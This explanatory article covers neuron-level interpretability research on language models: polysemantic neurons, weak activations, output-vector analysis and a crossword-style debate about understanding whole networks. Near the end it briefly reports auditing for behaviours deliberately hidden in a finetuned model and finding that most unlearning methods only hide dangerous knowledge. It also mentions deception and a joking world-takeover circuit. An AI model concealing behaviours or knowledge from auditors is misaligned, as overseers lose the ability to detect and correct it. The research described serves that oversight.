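Whether two texts "seem related" depends on who is looking, so Tigges and colleagues instead asked what computation the neuron takes part in. They described each neuron through its subcircuits, the small circuits it belongs to on particular inputs, and grouped similar subcircuits into modes. Some neurons have one mode, some have mostly one, and some have several.

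Comparing subcircuits is more definite than asking whether two phrases look alike. For example, a researcher can check whether the neuron for "diy" receives its input from different earlier neurons when the text contains "do it yourself", and whether it still has the same effect on later neurons. Someone still has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to share a mode. A strict threshold gives every neuron many modes and a lenient one gives most neurons a single mode, much as dictionary size determines how many features a sparse autoencoder finds.

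One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". The second mode could be a natural offshoot of the first because both words end in "ado", or because Colorado has tornadoes. The spelling explanation predicts that the neuron also responds to "avocado" and "desperado", while the weather explanation predicts that it responds to "hail". Because such explanations are easy to think of, a plausible explanation alone shouldn't settle whether a neuron has one meaning.

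Tigges and colleagues also use circuits to study how a model disambiguates a neuron's different meanings. A network can use one neuron for both Colorado and tornadoes as long as other active neurons indicate which is meant. Hinton and colleagues made the same point about coarse coding in 1986. But a person who reads only the activation of the Colorado and tornado neuron won't know which meaning applies.

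### Weak activations

A neuron's main job is usually the one that shows in its strongest activations. How much this leaves out depends on how we add things up. Imagine a neuron that, in 10,000 tokens of text, has an activation of 10 on one token and 0.5 on 200 others:

| | Tokens | Sum of activations | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Weak | 200 | 100 | 50 |

The strong activation accounts for two-thirds of the sum of squares, but the weak ones together add ten times as much to the residual stream as the strong one does. A perfect description of the strong activation may therefore still omit most of what the neuron contributes.

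Tigges and colleagues studied this by removing activations according to their strength, and they distinguish an effective range in which neurons are interpretable. But they also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. In a gated neuron, these would be activations where both sums are negative. If the gate's sum is −1 and the other sum is −3, the activation is about 0.8, compared with 8.6 when both sums are 3. If reasoning depends on such weak activations, a reader who considers only strong ones will miss part of what the model uses for the tasks people most want to understand.

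Neurons are also harder to interpret below the top of their activation range, as Shabalin and Piotrowski had found. This doesn't contradict the audits, which are about a neuron's main meaning. Most neurons can have one main meaning even if a large share of their activity has no clear meaning.

### Two Johns

The best evidence from outside Goodfire came on 23 November from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the name "John" more likely in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

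Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call this neuron polysemantic. Its output is the same in both cases, because every neuron has one fixed output vector. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always subtracts that vector. The automatic description of what activates it, released by Choi and colleagues in 2024, doesn't mention "John".

An output vector could still mix concepts, for instance by making both "John" and "volcano" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. That is much less mixing than most people would have expected from the literature on superposition, and the result does not depend on Cammarata's judgement. But it only measures mixing in what a neuron adds, so the John neuron counts as unmixed even though passwords and Gospels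 are unrelated. The 1 per cent and 90 per cent figures therefore measure different quantities.

They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This gives some support to the assumption that Geva and colleagues made, and called naive, when they translated output vectors into words. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons, as the connectionists expected, while each neuron can still be understood on its own.

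Other work bears on whether the remaining mixtures are arbitrary. Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for interference between seemingly unrelated features. They used interference patterns shared by two small models to design interventions on larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. These interventions shifted the larger models' behaviour in predictable ways, even though the researchers had no access to those models' internals.

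Patterns from small models carried over, which should not have happened if every network packed its features together at random. Gong et al. therefore reject the view that polysemanticity is purely random, which fits Cammarata's claim that features share a neuron for a reason. However, they describe the shared structure as only weakly aligned with human intuition, so it may be hard to explain each mixture with a phrase like "V shape".

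The result doesn't refute superposition either. In similar training texts, the same features tend to occur together or apart. If training tends to combine features that rarely occur together, different models may well end up with some of the same combinations, even though nobody would see a connection between the features.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

Cammarata hopes that understanding will speed up as it accumulates. He compares it to a crossword, in which each solved word constrains the ones that cross it, and thinks that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. Searching for "deception" among unexplained neurons may turn up a vague direction. A researcher who had mapped everything around it could see which smaller processes contribute to deceptive behaviour. Cammarata suggests that this might be most of what interpretability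 needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

Nanda doubts that the parts will give a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. Labelling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan. A million poles can form about 500 billion pairs, and the circuits researchers have traced involve far more than two neurons. If the 90 per cent figure is right and the circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement is a typical sample, about 20 of its neurons would not have one main job.

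The crossword comparison works only if a wrong description of one neuron clashes with the descriptions of its neighbours. But descriptions of neurons are less exact than words in a grid, so two slightly wrong ones can fit each other well. A harder test would be to replace a group of neurons with a hand-made copy built from the descriptions, as Olah's team did for the curve detector.

Shilov and colleagues found a group of 42 neurons, spread across four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that the model uses for multiplication: explicit products, prime factors and conversions from kilometres to miles. The model correctly completes "799 = 17 ×" with 47, but without the group it answers 43. The researchers know which neurons matter and what they are for, but they leave questions about a group's internal organisation, such as how these 42 neurons together arrive at 47, to future work.

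Neurons can be useful even when they are not fully understood. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything, and tested them on practical tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

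Comparing each neuron before and after finetuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap used neurons in a similar way to examine "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and examining the neurons helped to show how.
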